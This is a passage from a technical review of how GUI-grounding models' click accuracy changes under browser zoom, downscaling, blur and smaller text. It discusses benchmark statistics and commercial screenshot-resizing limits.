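The pooled test wrongly assumes 4,680 independent pairs. The benchmark has 390 pages, and each appears twelve times, once for every combination of three models, two instructions and two reasoning modes. If the new style covers part of a button, that page may produce a miss in all twelve combinations, and McNemar's test would count it as up to twelve separate pieces of evidence.

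Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats results from the same source as a group and grows when they rise and fall together. In his examples from language-model tests, it is 1.1 to 3 times the ordinary standard error. The style result is about 2.2 ordinary standard errors from zero, so a 12% increase in the standard error would take it below the usual threshold of 1.96. The zoom result is 9.1 ordinary standard errors from zero. Even if the twelve results for every page were exact copies, the standard error would grow by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and the zoom result would still be 2.6 standard errors from zero.

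Three perturbations with twelve comparisons each make 36 tests. At the 5% threshold, about two of them would be expected to be significant even if no perturbation had any effect. The one significant style result out of twelve could therefore be due to chance, whereas zoom's nine out of twelve are more than chance would plausibly produce. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

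### What 390 pairs can detect

A result that isn't significant may simply come from a test that is too small. The chance that a test detects an effect that really exists is its power, and by convention researchers want at least 80%. Miller's formula for the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect becomes, for paired clicks, approximately

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(flip rate / n)

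where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 390 pairs and a flip rate of 15%, this gives

2.8 × √(0.15 / 390) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points. A single comparison in GUI-Perturbed can therefore miss an effect of 3 or 4 points quite easily. When fewer clicks flip, the test is sharper. GTA1's flip rate for smaller text with direct instructions is only 4.2%, and there the limit is about 2.9 points. With relational instructions, where flip rates reach 21.5%, it rises to 6.6.

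None of the twelve text-shrink comparisons is significant. This makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a 2-point loss, which would matter to an agent that clicks hundreds of times a day. Detecting a loss that small in a single comparison would take about 2,900 pages if 15% of pages flip.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect, as Card and colleagues explain. With 390 pairs and 15% flips, only a measured change of about 4 points or more is significant. If the true loss is 2 points, the test will detect it about one time in six, and the measured loss will then be at least twice the true one. Someone who runs many such tests and reports only the significant results will therefore report inflated effects.

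### How many clicks would flip anyway?

A flip rate of 15% may overstate the effect of a perturbation, because some of those clicks might have changed if the tester had run the original screenshot twice. Without that rerun, the tester can't tell how many flips the perturbation caused.

GUI-Perturbed reports results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5-7B twice, which may indicate how much scores vary between reruns. One set appears next to the other two models, and the other next to versions that Wang and colleagues trained further. The hit rate on the original pages is 63.0% in one place and 63.3% in the other, and the zoom counts are 169 degraded and 79 improved against 162 and 76. If the second set comes from a rerun, the overall scores are quite stable. But a difference of 0.3 points is only about five clicks out of 1,560, and it could equally be the result of 65 clicks getting worse and 70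 getting better. Net figures don't show how many individual clicks changed, whether the changes come from a rerun or a perturbation.

*MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer substitute. It added a 28-pixel border to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro and ran GTA1-7B on both versions. The border is one visual token wide and leaves every element intact, yet 7.3% of the clicks went from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right, and the predicted position moved by 193 pixels on average. The resulting flip rate of 15.1% is about the same as for 70% zoom in GUI-Perturbed, with almost no net change in accuracy. ScreenSpot-Pro probably has more borderline pages because its targets are tiny. Still, the border result makes it hard to conclude much from the size of a flip rate alone. Zoom differs from the border in that its flips go mostly in one direction.

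An exact rerun should cause fewer flips than a border does, and possibly none. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a small text model processed the same sequences twice, one at a time, and none of its 32,640 token choices changed. When it processed 32 sequences together, which changes the rounding in the calculations, 0.19% of the choices flipped. Servers routinely group requests this way to save time.

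A rate of 0.19% per token is small for a pair of coordinates, which takes perhaps ten tokens. But if the token choices were independent, a written plan of 100 tokens would have about a 17% chance of at least one change. Most such changes wouldn't move the click, but some would. *Exact on Paper* also finds that longer answers flip more often, so testers should expect more rerun flips from models that reason in writing. Choosing tokens partly at random adds another source of flips.

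The effect of a perturbation can be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same test. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured both for text models that call software tools, and found that rewording the prompt changed scores more than repeating it did. This may not hold for clicks on small targets, and testers seldom check. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 29 recent papers on GUI grounding and found none that reported run-to-run variation on ScreenSpot-v2.

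The robotics paper *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests a method for rescuing a robot's failed attempts and, as a placebo, also reruns the robot without the method. It subtracts the placebo's rates of rescued and broken attempts from the method's. A GUI tester can do the same by running each original screenshot twice and counting the clicks that got worse (b₀) and better (c₀) without any perturbation. The perturbation then adds roughly (b − b₀) + (c − c₀) flips.

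The net change needs this correction less, because rerun flips should go both ways equally often and cancel out. They don't cancel if the tester keeps only the pages that the model got right the first time. Suppose a rerun flips 8% of all clicks, half in each direction, and the model's hit rate is 70%. Then 4 of every 70 pages that it got right, or nearly 6%, will become misses even without the perturbation, and the tester will wrongly attribute these misses to it.

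## Browser zoom

Of the three visual changes in GUI-Perturbed, only the 70% zoom clearly makes the models perform worse. The reason is less clear, because zooming out changes several properties of the page at once.

### What changes at 70%

Take a button 120 pixels wide and 32 high, with its top-left corner at (800, 400) on a full-HD screen. Scaling the page towards its top-left corner multiplies every length and coordinate by 0.7:

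| | At 100% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | (800, 400) | (560, 280) |
| Centre | (860, 416) | (602, 291) |
| Width and height | 120 × 32 | 84 × 22.4 |
| Area | 3,840 pixels | 1,882 pixels (49%) |
| Share of the screenshot | 0.19% | 0.09% |
| Area in visual tokens | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Label text | 14 pixels | 9.8 pixels |
| Height of page in view | 1,080 pixels | 1,543 pixels |

The button is now shorter than one of Qwen2.5-VL's 28-pixel visual tokens.

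Everything on the page shrinks by the same factor, and each element moves toward the corner by 30% of its distance from it. This button moves 287 pixels, a menu icon at (100, 50) moves 34, and a link at (1800, 1000) moves 618.

Real browser zoom would shrink the button just as much, but the page would reflow into a wider layout, which might put the button somewhere else. Its centre would still be at x = 602 in a left-aligned column, but at x = 890 in a centred column and at x = 1178 if the page attaches it to the right edge. Its vertical position can change too, since a paragraph above it may now need fewer lines. In an online shop that fits four products in a row, the wider layout may fit five, which moves the fifth product from the start of the second row to the end of the first. A test with real zoom therefore also measures how a model handles a new arrangement.

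### How much accuracy the models lose

GUI-Perturbed probably uses plain scaling, which keeps the arrangement. These are Wang and colleagues' hit rates with 95% confidence intervals, averaged over answers with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Instruction | Original (%) | 70% zoom (%) | Drop (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | Direct | 92.8 (90.3–95.3) | 89.2 (86.0–92.2) | 3.6 | 0.006 |
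| GTA1-7B | Relational | 65.8 (61.0–70.4) | 57.8 (52.9–62.7) | 7.9 | < 0.001 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Direct | 91.0 (88.1–93.8) | 84.9 (81.3–88.3) | 6.2 | < 0.001 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Relational | 35.0 (30.4–39.7) | 29.6 (25.0–34.2) | 5.4 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 86.9 (83.6–90.0) | 83.6 (79.9–87.2) | 3.3 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relational | 45.0 (40.1–49.9) | 40.1 (35.3–45.0) | 4.9 | 0.023 |

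Nine of the twelve comparisons are significant when the two reasoning modes are counted separately: all four for UI-TARS, three for GTA1 and two for Qwen2.5-VL.

In every row, the intervals for the original and zoomed pages overlap, but this doesn't contradict the p-values. Each interval describes one hit rate and includes the variation between easy and hard pages, while pairing the original and zoomed results removes most of that variation. The published flip rates give a rough interval for the drop in hit rate of about 3 to 12 points for GTA1 with relational instructions and about 0 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions. These intervals are too wide to show that zoom affects one model less than another.

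Wang and colleagues describe the effect as strongest for relational instructions. As a share of their original hits, all three models do lose more on relational instructions (11 to 15%) than on direct ones (4 to 7%), possibly because the model has to find two elements, the landmark and the target, and both have shrunk. Measured in points, UI-TARS loses slightly more on direct instructions, but it had few relational hits to begin with.

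### Do the models remember where things were?

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the models "encode absolute spatial positions at a fixed scale", so zooming breaks the associations they have learned. As evidence, they report that some clicks on the zoomed pages land on whatever element now occupies the target's old position. For the example button, that would be an element that the scaling moved from about (1229, 594) to (860, 416).

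The hit rates limit how much memory of the old positions can explain. With direct instructions, the models still hit 84 to 89% of the targets on the zoomed pages, even though most of these targets have moved well away from their old positions. A model that clicked purely from memory would miss nearly all of them. Each model also receives only the zoomed screenshot, so it could know the old positions only from training on the same website or similar ones. Memory may still influence where a model clicks when it is unsure.

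The clicks at old positions are suggestive, but Wang and colleagues don't count them, and some will occur by chance. On a crowded page, a stray click often lands on some element. Near the top-left corner, the target hardly moves, so a near miss may fall on its old position. A fair test would compare, among all misses on zoomed pages, the share that fall in the target's old box with the share that fall in the old box of a target from another page.

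Such clicks could also result from poor visibility. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons of different sizes into screenshots to find a suitable size for their *ScreenHaystack* experiments. They warn that when an icon is too small to recognise, a model may give the same coordinates wherever the icon is, or reply that there is no such icon. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) found that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered (0, 0) on 46% of the items in one test. If a model clicks a habitual position because it can't make out the target, the target's size is the cause of the miss, even though the habit determines where the click goes.

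### Position matters, but zoom may move targets to easier places

*ScreenHaystack* also contains the best evidence that position affects accuracy when nothing else changes. Li, Sun and colleagues placed icons in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid on ten large screenshots, in three designs, which made 48,000 tests per model. Every model had "blind zones" where it did much worse. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, these were mostly towards the right of the screen.

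They then moved real targets from ScreenSpot-Pro without resizing them, by shifting the whole screenshot so that whatever left the picture at one edge came back at the opposite edge. Shifting targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 30.2 points for GTA1 and 28.8 for UI-TARS. Over five models the average loss was 17.6 points, and shifting targets out of blind zones raised accuracy by 8.1 points. The seam left by the wrap-around can't explain these changes, since shifts that kept a target in the same kind of region changed accuracy by less than a point on average.

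These losses are far larger than anything in the zoom test and support part of Wang and colleagues' view. Li, Sun and colleagues also trained models on artificial data with no targets in one part of the screen, and accuracy fell in that part, so models do learn where targets tend to be.

But the change in target positions may not be what hurts the models on zoomed pages. Scaling towards the top-left corner moves every target left, away from the right side of the screen, where GTA1 and UI-TARS are weakest. Jahin and Parvez found a similar preference for the left in a pool of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each instruction in their test had a correct element and a decoy, and the models clicked on either element 2.7 times as often when the correct one was on the left. If these preferences carry over to GUI-Perturbed's web pages, the new positions should make the targets easier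 to hit, and the other effects of zoom would lower accuracy by more than the 3 to 8 points measured. But the blind-zone maps come from larger screenshots of desktop programs, so they may not match full-HD web pages exactly.

### Smaller targets are harder to hit

Zooming out leaves less room for error because it shrinks the target. A click aimed at the centre of the example button can stray 16 pixels up or down and still hit it at 100% zoom, but only 11 at 70%. If a model's clicks scattered vertically around the centre with a standard deviation of 6 pixels at every zoom level, it would hit the original button 99.2% of the time and the smaller one 93.8% of the time. This hypothetical model would lose 5.4 points, about as much as the real ones, without remembering any positions. Its misses would land just above or below the button. If the scatter shrank in proportion to the page, accuracy would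 not fall.

Several studies from 2026 compare accuracy across targets of different sizes:

- *PointerBench* (2026) tests precise clicking in spreadsheets, documents and professional programs. Models hit the largest quarter of the targets 10.7 points more often than the smallest quarter, but size does not fully explain their errors.
- *MedSPOT* (2026) tests clinical software. Small targets are consistently the hardest, wherever the boundaries between small, medium and large are drawn.
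- Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, attribute most failures on high-resolution screens to small targets. Their method matches the enlargement to the estimated size of the target and has the model check the result, which adds 7.4 to 20.6 points on two benchmarks.

Comparing small elements with large ones can mislead, because many small elements are icons without a label, and models can find these harder to locate than text. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent 8-billion-parameter model, hits 69.8% of text targets but only 20.0% of icons. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same target at several sizes, cropping the screenshot more and more tightly so that the target fills more of the picture. With a suitable crop, the models found 24.1% of the targets they had missed on the full screen and lost only 1.3% of those they had hit.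 When cropping turned a miss into a hit, the target typically filled about 0.32% of the picture at the mildest crop that worked. Zooming out shrinks the example button from 0.19% of the screenshot to 0.09%, which takes it further from the size at which models tend to succeed.

Enlargement helps only up to a point. Liu and colleagues find that accuracy peaks when the crop keeps between 6% and 25% of the screen, and falls with tighter crops, which remove useful surroundings. Cropping generally lowers accuracy on targets that already fill more than 2% of the screen.

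Accuracy seems more likely to fall gradually as a target covers fewer pixels than to drop suddenly at 28 pixels, where a button becomes shorter than one token. Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether targets near the boundary between two tokens are harder to hit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.0% near boundaries and 54.1% elsewhere, but the 32-billion-parameter version did slightly better near boundaries.

Smaller text alone is a less likely cause, because GUI-Perturbed's text-shrink variant had no significant effect. However, that variant is milder and never reduces text below 11 pixels.

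### More competitors and less stable clicks

The extra content visible at 70% zoom may also distract the agent from the target. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies high resolution and intricate, ambiguous elements as main sources of grounding errors.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of extra content by placing one or three unrelated screenshots beside the correct one, without resizing it. Most models became less accurate, although the target had as many pixels as before. The models that struggled most with small targets weren't consistently the ones most affected by clutter, which suggests two separate weaknesses. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of extra content, because the larger canvas often moves the target and always makes it a smaller share of the image. It also adds at least a whole screen of content, while 70% zoom adds less than half a screen if the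 page's width stays fixed.

Another possibility is that the models recognise the target but can't pinpoint its position reliably. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* draws this conclusion for cluttered, high-resolution screens. The border experiment by Zhang and colleagues in *MVP* also suggests this. GTA1 hit 49.8% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets with one picture, but it hit 57.5% in at least one of the two pictures, so it could find some of the targets it had missed. Its clicks also moved further between the two pictures when the screenshot was larger or the target smaller.

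Instability alone can't explain the zoom results, because zoom turned about twice as many hits into misses as misses into hits, whereas the border turned slightly more misses into hits than the reverse. Unstable clicks combined with smaller targets would produce the zoom imbalance, since a click that shifts is less likely to land in a smaller box. This explanation fits the published numbers at least as well as the explanation that the models remember where each button used to be, and it doesn't require any such memory.

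### Experiments that would separate the causes

Wang and colleagues could use the clicks they already have to help determine whether the loss comes from remembered positions or from smaller targets. Every target shrinks by the same factor, but those far from the top-left corner move more. The loss should therefore grow with distance from the corner if remembered positions are the cause, and depend mainly on the targets' original size if shrinkage is the cause.

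New screenshots would give clearer answers. Each test below changes a different combination of properties of the example button:

| Test | Size of button and text | Position | Extra content in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 70% zoom | Smaller | Moved | Yes |
| Full-size page, shifted until the button's centre is at (602, 291) | Same | Moved | No, with wrap-around |
| Page shrunk towards the button's own centre, new content covered | Smaller | Same | No |
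| 70% zoom, new content covered | Smaller | Moved | No |
| 70% zoom, whole picture enlarged to 2743 × 1543 | Same | Same in pixels | Yes |
| 130% zoom | Larger | Moved | No |

Shifting the page without scaling it directly tests the effect of position. If accuracy falls as much as it does under ordinary zoom, the change in position is enough to explain the loss. Shrinking the page towards the button's centre tests the effect of size, because the button loses half its area but a remembered click at (860, 416) would still hit it. Covering the content that zooming out reveals shows how much of the loss comes from extra elements the model could click by mistake.

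Enlarging the zoomed-out picture restores the button's size to 120 by 32 pixels and its centre to (860, 416), while keeping the extra content. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from the smaller number of pixels or the changed coordinates. If it doesn't, the likely causes are the extra content and the button's smaller share of the picture. Stretching a finished screenshot would blur the text, so it is better to have the browser draw the 70% page at a higher pixel density. The resulting picture takes about 5,400 visual tokens, well within Qwen2.5-VL's default limit.

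Zooming in may be the most informative test for the effort it takes. At 130%, the button measures 156 by 42 pixels and its centre is at (1118, 541). The models should do worse if they rely on remembered positions or are used to pages at 100%, and better if small targets are the problem. The tester would have to leave out targets that the larger scale pushes off the screen, and use plain scaling so that the page doesn't reflow.

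### Commercial and newer models

GUI-Perturbed doesn't test commercial agents, so it doesn't show whether they lose 3 to 8 points too. Smaller targets alone should lower the best commercial agents' scores by less than that. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, less than the example button at 70% zoom. However, most of those screenshots have higher resolutions, so a target that fills the same share of the screenshot has more pixels.

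Anyone running a zoom test on a commercial model also needs to know what size of image the model receives. Jahin and Parvez report that the providers they used shrink large screenshots on their servers without notice, Anthropic to at most 1,568 pixels on the long side and OpenAI to about 1,024. In a full-HD screenshot at 70% zoom, the example button would then measure about 69 by 18 pixels for Anthropic's models and 45 by 12 for OpenAI's, so the same file would be a more severe test for OpenAI's models.

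If the tester doesn't scale the returned coordinates back up, the clicks land too close to the top-left corner and look like model errors. Jahin and Parvez had to correct 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro for this reason. They avoided further scaling errors by resizing each screenshot to a known size before sending it.

Methods that enlarge part of a screenshot give indirect evidence about newer models. *GUI-Lens* (2026) gives models such as GPT-5.5 enlarged crops and finds that icons depend on the enlarged view more than text does. The gain varies widely between models. An earlier method, AdaZoom-GUI, adds 33.8 points for GLM-5.3-Flash but only 0.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Cropping also removes competing elements, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. Still, because the gains differ so much, the zoom losses of three related 7-billion-parameter models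 are a poor guide to the loss in any other model.

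## Lower resolution, blur and noise

Shrinking a finished screenshot makes buttons smaller, as zooming out in a browser does, but it keeps the layout and brings no extra content into view. It also removes detail, so the text stays blurred when the image is enlarged again, whereas zooming back in restores a page in the browser.

### What happens to 12-pixel text

These are the effects of shrinking a full-HD screenshot that contains 12-pixel text. In common screen typefaces, a lowercase letter such as "x" is about half as high as the font size:

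| Size of the picture | Share of pixels left | Text size (pixels) | Height of an "x" (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 100% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 1456 × 819 | 58% | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 1280 × 720 | 44% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 960 × 540 | 25% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 588 × 336 | 10% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 512 × 288 | 7% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Shrinking a screenshot from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide makes each new pixel cover one and a half old ones in each direction. If two strokes of an "m" are each one black pixel wide, with one white pixel between them, simple averaging turns those three pixels into two of the same dark grey. A solid bar of that grey would give the same two pixels, so no later processing can tell whether there was a gap. A model may still guess the word from its length and surroundings.

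### How commercial tools resize screenshots

Many deployed agents work with shrunken screenshots. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives two sets of size limits for Claude models. On the standard tier, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may use at most 1,568 visual tokens of 28 by 28 pixels. Both full-HD and 4K screenshots shrink to 1456 by 819. The high-resolution tier allows 2,576 pixels per side and 4,784 tokens, which leaves full HD unchanged and reduces 4K to 2576 by 1449.

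Anthropic's servers shrink oversized images in ordinary requests. With its current tool for operating computers, however, the server rejects an oversized screenshot, so the developer's program has to shrink it first and scale Claude's clicks back up, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. If the program sends a full-HD screen at 1280 by 720, the centre of the Submit button from earlier is at (680, 413). Multiplying by 1.5 gives the correct click at about (1020, 620). Without this step, the program would click 340 pixels too far left and about 207 too high.

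Anthropic recommends screens of 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720 for general desktop tasks. A developer who sets up a virtual display at either size loses no detail, because programs still draw 12-pixel text at 12 pixels and fit less on the screen. Shrinking a screenshot does destroy detail, but an agent with access to the live screen can take another. Claude, for example, can use a zoom action that captures part of the screen at full resolution.

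OpenAI's limits are looser. GPT-6 Astra's default setting leaves full-HD and 4K screenshots at their original size, so the limit of about 1,024 pixels that Jahin and Parvez reported doesn't apply to it. The "low" setting shrinks the screenshot to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves 12-pixel text about 3 pixels high, and OpenAI advises developers to avoid it for computer use. For developers who need to shrink screenshots themselves, OpenAI reports strong performance at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900. They then have to convert click coordinates back to the original screen size, as with Claude.

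Gemini models give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screenshot, according to Google's *Computer use*. The Submit button would be at about (531, 574), which the developer's program converts to pixels using the screen size. One horizontal grid step is 1.9 pixels on a full-HD screen and 3.8 on a 4K screen, which is precise enough for all but the smallest targets.

As with zoom tests, the same file can therefore be a harder test for one model than for another. Reducing a full-HD screenshot to 1280 pixels wide cuts the width that GPT-6 Astra receives by a third, but cuts it by only 12% for a standard-tier Claude model, which would have received a narrower image anyway.

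Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names mismatched coordinates as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Downscaling also removes detail. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen is about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. Anthropic advises against resolutions below 960 by 540 and found that common resizing algorithms gave identical results. It publishes no accuracy figures for these tests.

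### An early test with very small pictures

In April 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested the models SeeClick, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B on ScreenSpot-v2. Their lowest resolution, given as "256x784 pixels", is almost certainly a limit on total pixels rather than a width and height. OS-Atlas and UGround are based on Qwen2-VL, in which each visual token covers 28 by 28, or 784, pixels. A limit of 256 tokens therefore allows 200,704 pixels, the same number as in the 448-by-448 image that SeeClick always receives. This limit shrinks a full-HD screenshot to about 588 by 336 pixels, far below any resolution Anthropic or OpenAI recommends for computer use.

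The hit rates fell as follows:

| Target | OS-Atlas, high (%) | OS-Atlas, low (%) | Loss (points) | UGround, high (%) | UGround, low (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1 | 72.4 | 21.7 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 1.7 |
| Phone, icon | 73.0 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 83.9 | 70.1 | 13.8 |
| Desktop, text | 92.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 9.8 |
| Desktop, icon | 66.4 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 75.7 | 55.0 | 20.7 |
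| Web, text | 89.3 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 91.9 | 65.8 | 26.1 |
| Web, icon | 78.3 | 37.4 | 40.9 | 78.3 | 50.7 | 27.6 |
| Average | 82.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 86.8 | 70.2 | 16.6 |

Both models lose least on phones, probably because phones draw each unit of interface size with two or three pixels. Text 12 units high may therefore be 36 pixels high in the screenshot. On a phone screenshot of 1170 by 2532 pixels, the budget would reduce that text to about 9 pixels, compared with under 4 for 12-pixel text on a full-HD desktop. Phone screens also tend to hold fewer elements.

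UGround loses more points on icons than on text on all three platforms. OS-Atlas loses more points on text on desktops and websites, but it also started with more hits on text. As a share of the original hits, both models lose more on icons on every platform, though the difference is tiny for OS-Atlas on websites. One possible reason is that a blurred word keeps its length and its place among other words, while a small icon may have only its shape to identify it.

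Low resolution hurts accuracy partly because the picture loses detail and partly because of how the model was trained. UGround hits 70% of the targets under the same pixel budget at which OS-Atlas hits 45%, so the shrunken pictures must contain enough detail to find many of the targets that OS-Atlas misses. SeeClick, an older model, reaches 52%. It was trained on 448 by 448 pictures, while OS-Atlas may have been trained on too few small ones.

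### Lost detail or small targets?

Newer models lose less accuracy, though the test was milder. In *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well models locate buttons on a phone seen through smart glasses. As an intermediate step, they shrank ordinary phone screenshots until the targets covered as many pixels as in the camera's view, and made no other changes. The average hit rate of ten open models fell from 94.8% to 85.4%. The losses ranged from 3.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 11.4 for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. On a smaller sample of the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 97.2% to 90.1% and GPT-6 Luna from 95.8% to 86.6%.

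Each model then tried again on an enlarged crop around its first guess. The ten models' average rose to 92.2%, recovering 6.8 of the 9.4 points lost, even though enlarging a shrunken picture adds no detail. Much of what the models needed was evidently still in the picture, but too small for them to use. As in other cropping tests, some of the gain may come from having fewer competing elements or from the second attempt.

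When Wang, Sun and colleagues placed the screenshot in a photograph of the phone's surroundings, tilted as the camera would see it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 90.1% to 95.0%. The open models' average fell to 77.7%, as would be expected with the added perspective and background. The targets were no larger than before, so target size alone can't explain Claude's trouble with the shrunken screenshot. Claude may handle very small images badly.

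A tester could separate the effect of lost detail from that of small size by shrinking a full-HD screenshot to 1280 by 720 and then enlarging it back to 1920 by 1080. Each button would keep its original coordinates and cover as many visual tokens as before, but fine detail would be missing. If accuracy fell on the smaller screenshot and returned to its original level on the enlarged one, the tester could conclude that the reduced size, rather than the lost detail, had caused the drop.

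*DiMo-GUI* (2025), which introduces a method for improving grounding at test time, starts from the observation that performance drops as screenshot resolution rises. This doesn't contradict the shrinking tests, which compare two versions of the same screen. High-resolution screenshots usually come from large monitors full of small controls, so they show harder screens.

Much later work tries to recover detail where it is needed. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains a model to narrow its focus step by step. Starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it reaches 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-TARS scores 42.0% in GUI-Perturbed's comparison, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. *RankGround* (2026) saves time by having a small model choose a promising region and then calling the grounding model only once. Such methods help only if the first stage picks the right region, which it often has to do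 from the shrunken picture.

### Blur, noise and colour filters

Zhao and colleagues also applied four filters: random noise, blur, colour shifts and contrast changes. Blur caused the largest loss, 5.3 points for OS-Atlas. By the formula given earlier, a test on all of ScreenSpot-v2 can reliably detect a change of about 3 points if 15% of clicks flip. The blur result is therefore probably real, but some of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

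The paper tests one drastic reduction in resolution and four filters, but doesn't state how strong the filters were. Its results therefore don't establish that resolution matters and blur doesn't. Shrinking a picture also blurs it, and a strong enough blur would make any label unreadable. A fairer comparison would match the severity of the changes, for instance by the share of labels that people can still read. Effects may also combine, as resolution and dark themes do in OpenApps.

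Zhao and colleagues left out changes in lighting, perspective and rotation, which are standard in tests of models that handle photographs. The operating system copies a screenshot's pixels directly, without a camera, so it doesn't introduce these changes. Random pixel noise isn't very realistic either, because it imitates the errors of a camera sensor. Compression is a more likely source of damage. Anthropic accepts JPEG screenshots and suggests compressing large ones, and JPEG can leave faint smudges around letters.

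Lighting and perspective matter when the agent sees the screen through a camera. Wang, Sun and colleagues displayed 536 phone screens and photographed each with four headsets or pairs of glasses in four kinds of light. The ten open models averaged 48.5% on these photographs, 29.2 points lower than on clean screenshots with the same size, tilt and background. The gap was about 35 points for 20-pixel targets and 8 points for 200-pixel targets. The researchers didn't separate the effects of blur, reflections and the camera's processing, but the size of the loss is a reason not to read too much into a 5-point result with mild filters.

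The models also ranked differently on the photographs, so a ranking on clean screenshots is a poor basis for choosing a model for degraded ones. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest score of the ten on clean screenshots and the highest on photographs, while Muse Glimmer-30B fell from second place to last.

### Ordinary changes and optimised ones

The filters and reductions described so far do not depend on the model being tested. A tester picks a type and strength of noise, applies it at random and measures the average hit rate. This average-case test is suited to estimating how often an agent will fail because of an unusual screen or a badly compressed picture.

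A worst-case test checks whether any change within a given limit makes the model fail. The tester uses the model's internals to search for pixel changes that cause errors but are too faint for people to notice. Zhao and colleagues found that such changes made UGround lose about 41% of its correct clicks at high resolution and OS-Atlas about 59%. At low resolution, the three models lost between 63% and 73%. Changes meant to steer the click to a chosen spot worked much less often, except against SeeClick.

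OS-Atlas thus lost only about 6% of its hits to visible blur, but more than half to changes that people would hardly see. A simplified model shows how this is possible. A full-HD screenshot contains about 6.2 million colour values. Suppose that each has the same small influence on where the model clicks. If every value changes by a small amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of values. If all the changes push the click the same way, their effects add up:

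aligned effect / typical random effect ≈ n / √n = √n ≈ 2,500

Real neural networks aren't this regular, but random noise is still extremely unlikely to produce a harmful combination, however many samples a tester draws. Passing an ordinary noise test therefore provides almost no evidence that a model resists optimised changes. Conversely, a model trained to withstand imperceptible changes may still fail on a screenshot shrunk to a third of its width, because shrinking alters the pixels around every letter far more than the limit used in training.

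## Text size, typeface and legibility

To follow an instruction such as "Click on 'Submit' button", a GUI agent has to read the labels on the screen before it can find the one that matches. Changing the text therefore tests the agent's reading first, and then its ability to locate the label.

How well the agent has to read depends on the page. If the only other button is "Cancel", the agent can identify the right button from the length of its label and a letter or two. To pick a flight by its number, it has to read every digit. A model that reads each character correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, reads a whole five-character code correctly only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

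### The text-shrink rule

The text-shrink variant in GUI-Perturbed sets font sizes by a single rule, which Wang and colleagues give in their pseudocode:

new size = max(0.8 × old size, 11 pixels)

GUI-DR shrinks text larger than 13.75 pixels by a fifth, and text between 11 and 13.75 pixels to 11. Taken literally, the rule would also enlarge text smaller than 11 pixels. GUI-DR also relaxes the page's overflow settings, presumably so that boxes don't cut off their text.

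The 70% zoom has no such floor. The table compares the two variants and adds the height of a capital letter, which is about 0.7 times the font size in common screen typefaces:

| Original text (pixels) | Text shrink | Capital letter | 70% zoom | Capital letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.6 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
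| 10 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

Zoom therefore shrinks text more than the text-shrink variant does at every size, and the gap is widest for small print. A 12-pixel label loses 8% of its size under text shrink and 30% under zoom. Text shrink actually enlarges a 10-pixel footnote, while zoom makes it smaller.

### A null result for a mild change

In GUI-Perturbed, shrinking the text flipped the outcome of 10.7% of clicks but had no significant effect in any of the twelve comparisons. GTA1 did worse on 90 pairs and better on 73, Qwen2.5-VL did worse on 98 and better on 75, and UI-TARS did worse on 79 and better on 85.

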